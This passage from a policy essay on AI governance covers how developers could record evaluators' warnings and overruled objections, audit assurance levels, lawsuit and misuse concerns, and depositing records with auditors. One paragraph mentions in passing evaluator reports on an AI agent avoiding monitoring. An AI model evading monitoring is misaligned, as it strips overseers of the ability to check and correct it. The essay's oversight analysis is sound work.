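Anthropic does promise to look back at the substance of some decisions. When it starts using certain models internally between risk reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether it still appears reasonable given important new information. This is close to the follow-up date that all three cases lacked. But Anthropic assesses its own decision, and the promise doesn't cover public releases. Extending the promise to every objection the company had overruled since the last report would add perhaps a page to the report.

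### How much an auditor has to take on trust

A complete record can still be false. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can provide. They consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company.

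The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Nobody can yet do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons, so it also recommends research and early pilots to make such audits possible.

If a decision record states that the board received an evaluator's warning on 3 March, an auditor who relies on the company's information can check that the entry exists and fits the other dates. An auditor who can also see governance records and interview staff can read the board papers and ask a director what she remembers. It is far harder to rule out that somebody forged the papers and coached the director. A hash of the papers published in March would help rule out a later forgery, but it would not show whether the director had been coached.

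Keeping all ten items therefore doesn't by itself give an AI company a higher level of assurance. It does reduce an auditor's work, because a specific claim about a date or a test is much easier to disprove than a general claim to have considered all feedback.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to list their assumptions and to expire automatically when an assumption no longer holds. The same rule would work well for an evaluator's advice. If a developer retrains a model after a warning, the record should list the warning as unresolved until somebody tests the model again. For Claude Opus 4, the record would have listed the warning as unresolved on launch day and partly resolved four weeks later.

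### Lawsuits, misuse and boilerplate

A rule meant to preserve evidence of disagreements could reduce it, because a written warning that a company rejected would help anyone who later sues the company. The company's lawyers may tell staff to phone the evaluator instead of writing, and an evaluator who expects a court to read its advice may choose milder words.

Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may worry about the legal and reputational consequences of what evaluators find. They think clear procedures for publication, redaction and court-ordered disclosure can manage part of the risk. Item 304 counts disagreements that the auditor expressed only in conversation, which removes a reason to avoid putting them in writing. It can be this strict because public companies can't avoid being audited, whereas a developer that fears a lawsuit can often invite fewer evaluators.

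It would help to keep the record short, because an auditor needs the advice, the decision and the reasons, not every draft and chat message. The NRC's experience also offers some evidence that formal dissent doesn't have to damage working relationships. NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing opinions and still worked there. All nine who replied felt that management had heard them, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. But the survey left out everyone who had quit, and they may well have been less happy.

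Another objection is that the details could help people misuse a model. An attacker might use an evaluator's report on how an AI agent avoids monitoring, or a precise account of what the company changed. Most of the ten items carry little of this risk. The job title of the person who approved a release wouldn't help anyone misuse a model, nor would the date on which the board heard about a warning. Both are among the items missing in all three cases, so fear of misuse doesn't explain why companies leave them out.

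The worry about boilerplate is better founded. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise", and securities practice suggests how this could happen. Cooley advises companies to describe an auditor's departure in the rule's own terms and notes that they commonly reuse the same disclosure the following year. Standard wording does no harm for some facts. Readers are better off if every company has to choose between "resigned" and "dismissed" than if some can write that they "parted ways". But stock phrases are useless for explaining reasons, because "We carefully considered the evaluator's feedback" would fit any objection.

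The best protection against empty reasons is to ask for facts that change with each decision, such as the version tested, the test used, and the score before and after. Publishing the evaluator's reply next to the company's reason also helps, because a company is less likely to give an empty reason if the evaluator can point out there that it never answered the question.

### Depositing the record in confidence

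A developer could also give the complete record to an independent auditor or a regulator on the day of the decision, and publish a shorter version showing how many recommendations it had received and rejected, who had decided, and when it would review the decision. Only the auditor or regulator would see the dangerous or commercially sensitive details. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar split for audit reports, with full versions going to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted copy. Some of this information already goes to the AI Office under European rules.

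Depositing the record with an auditor answers the objection about misuse well, but it answers the objection about lawsuits less well, because a court may be able to order the auditor to hand the record over. An auditor that the developer pays also needs oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees company auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

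A confidential record is of little use if nobody opens it, so the developer and the auditor would need to agree in advance when someone must. Someone should open it after a serious incident and on the follow-up date. Item 304 suggests a third occasion, the arrival of a new auditor. Under that rule, a company that changes auditor must state whether it has authorised the old auditor to respond fully to the new one's questions about its disagreements with the company, and explain any limits. If AI developers made the same statement, a new evaluator could learn from its predecessor about unresolved warnings without either of them publishing anything.

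OpenAI could have settled much of the dispute over gpt-oss by depositing its thresholds with METR or an auditor in July 2025, before running the tests. Whoever held them could then have told the public in August whether OpenAI had changed them and whether the model had stayed below them.
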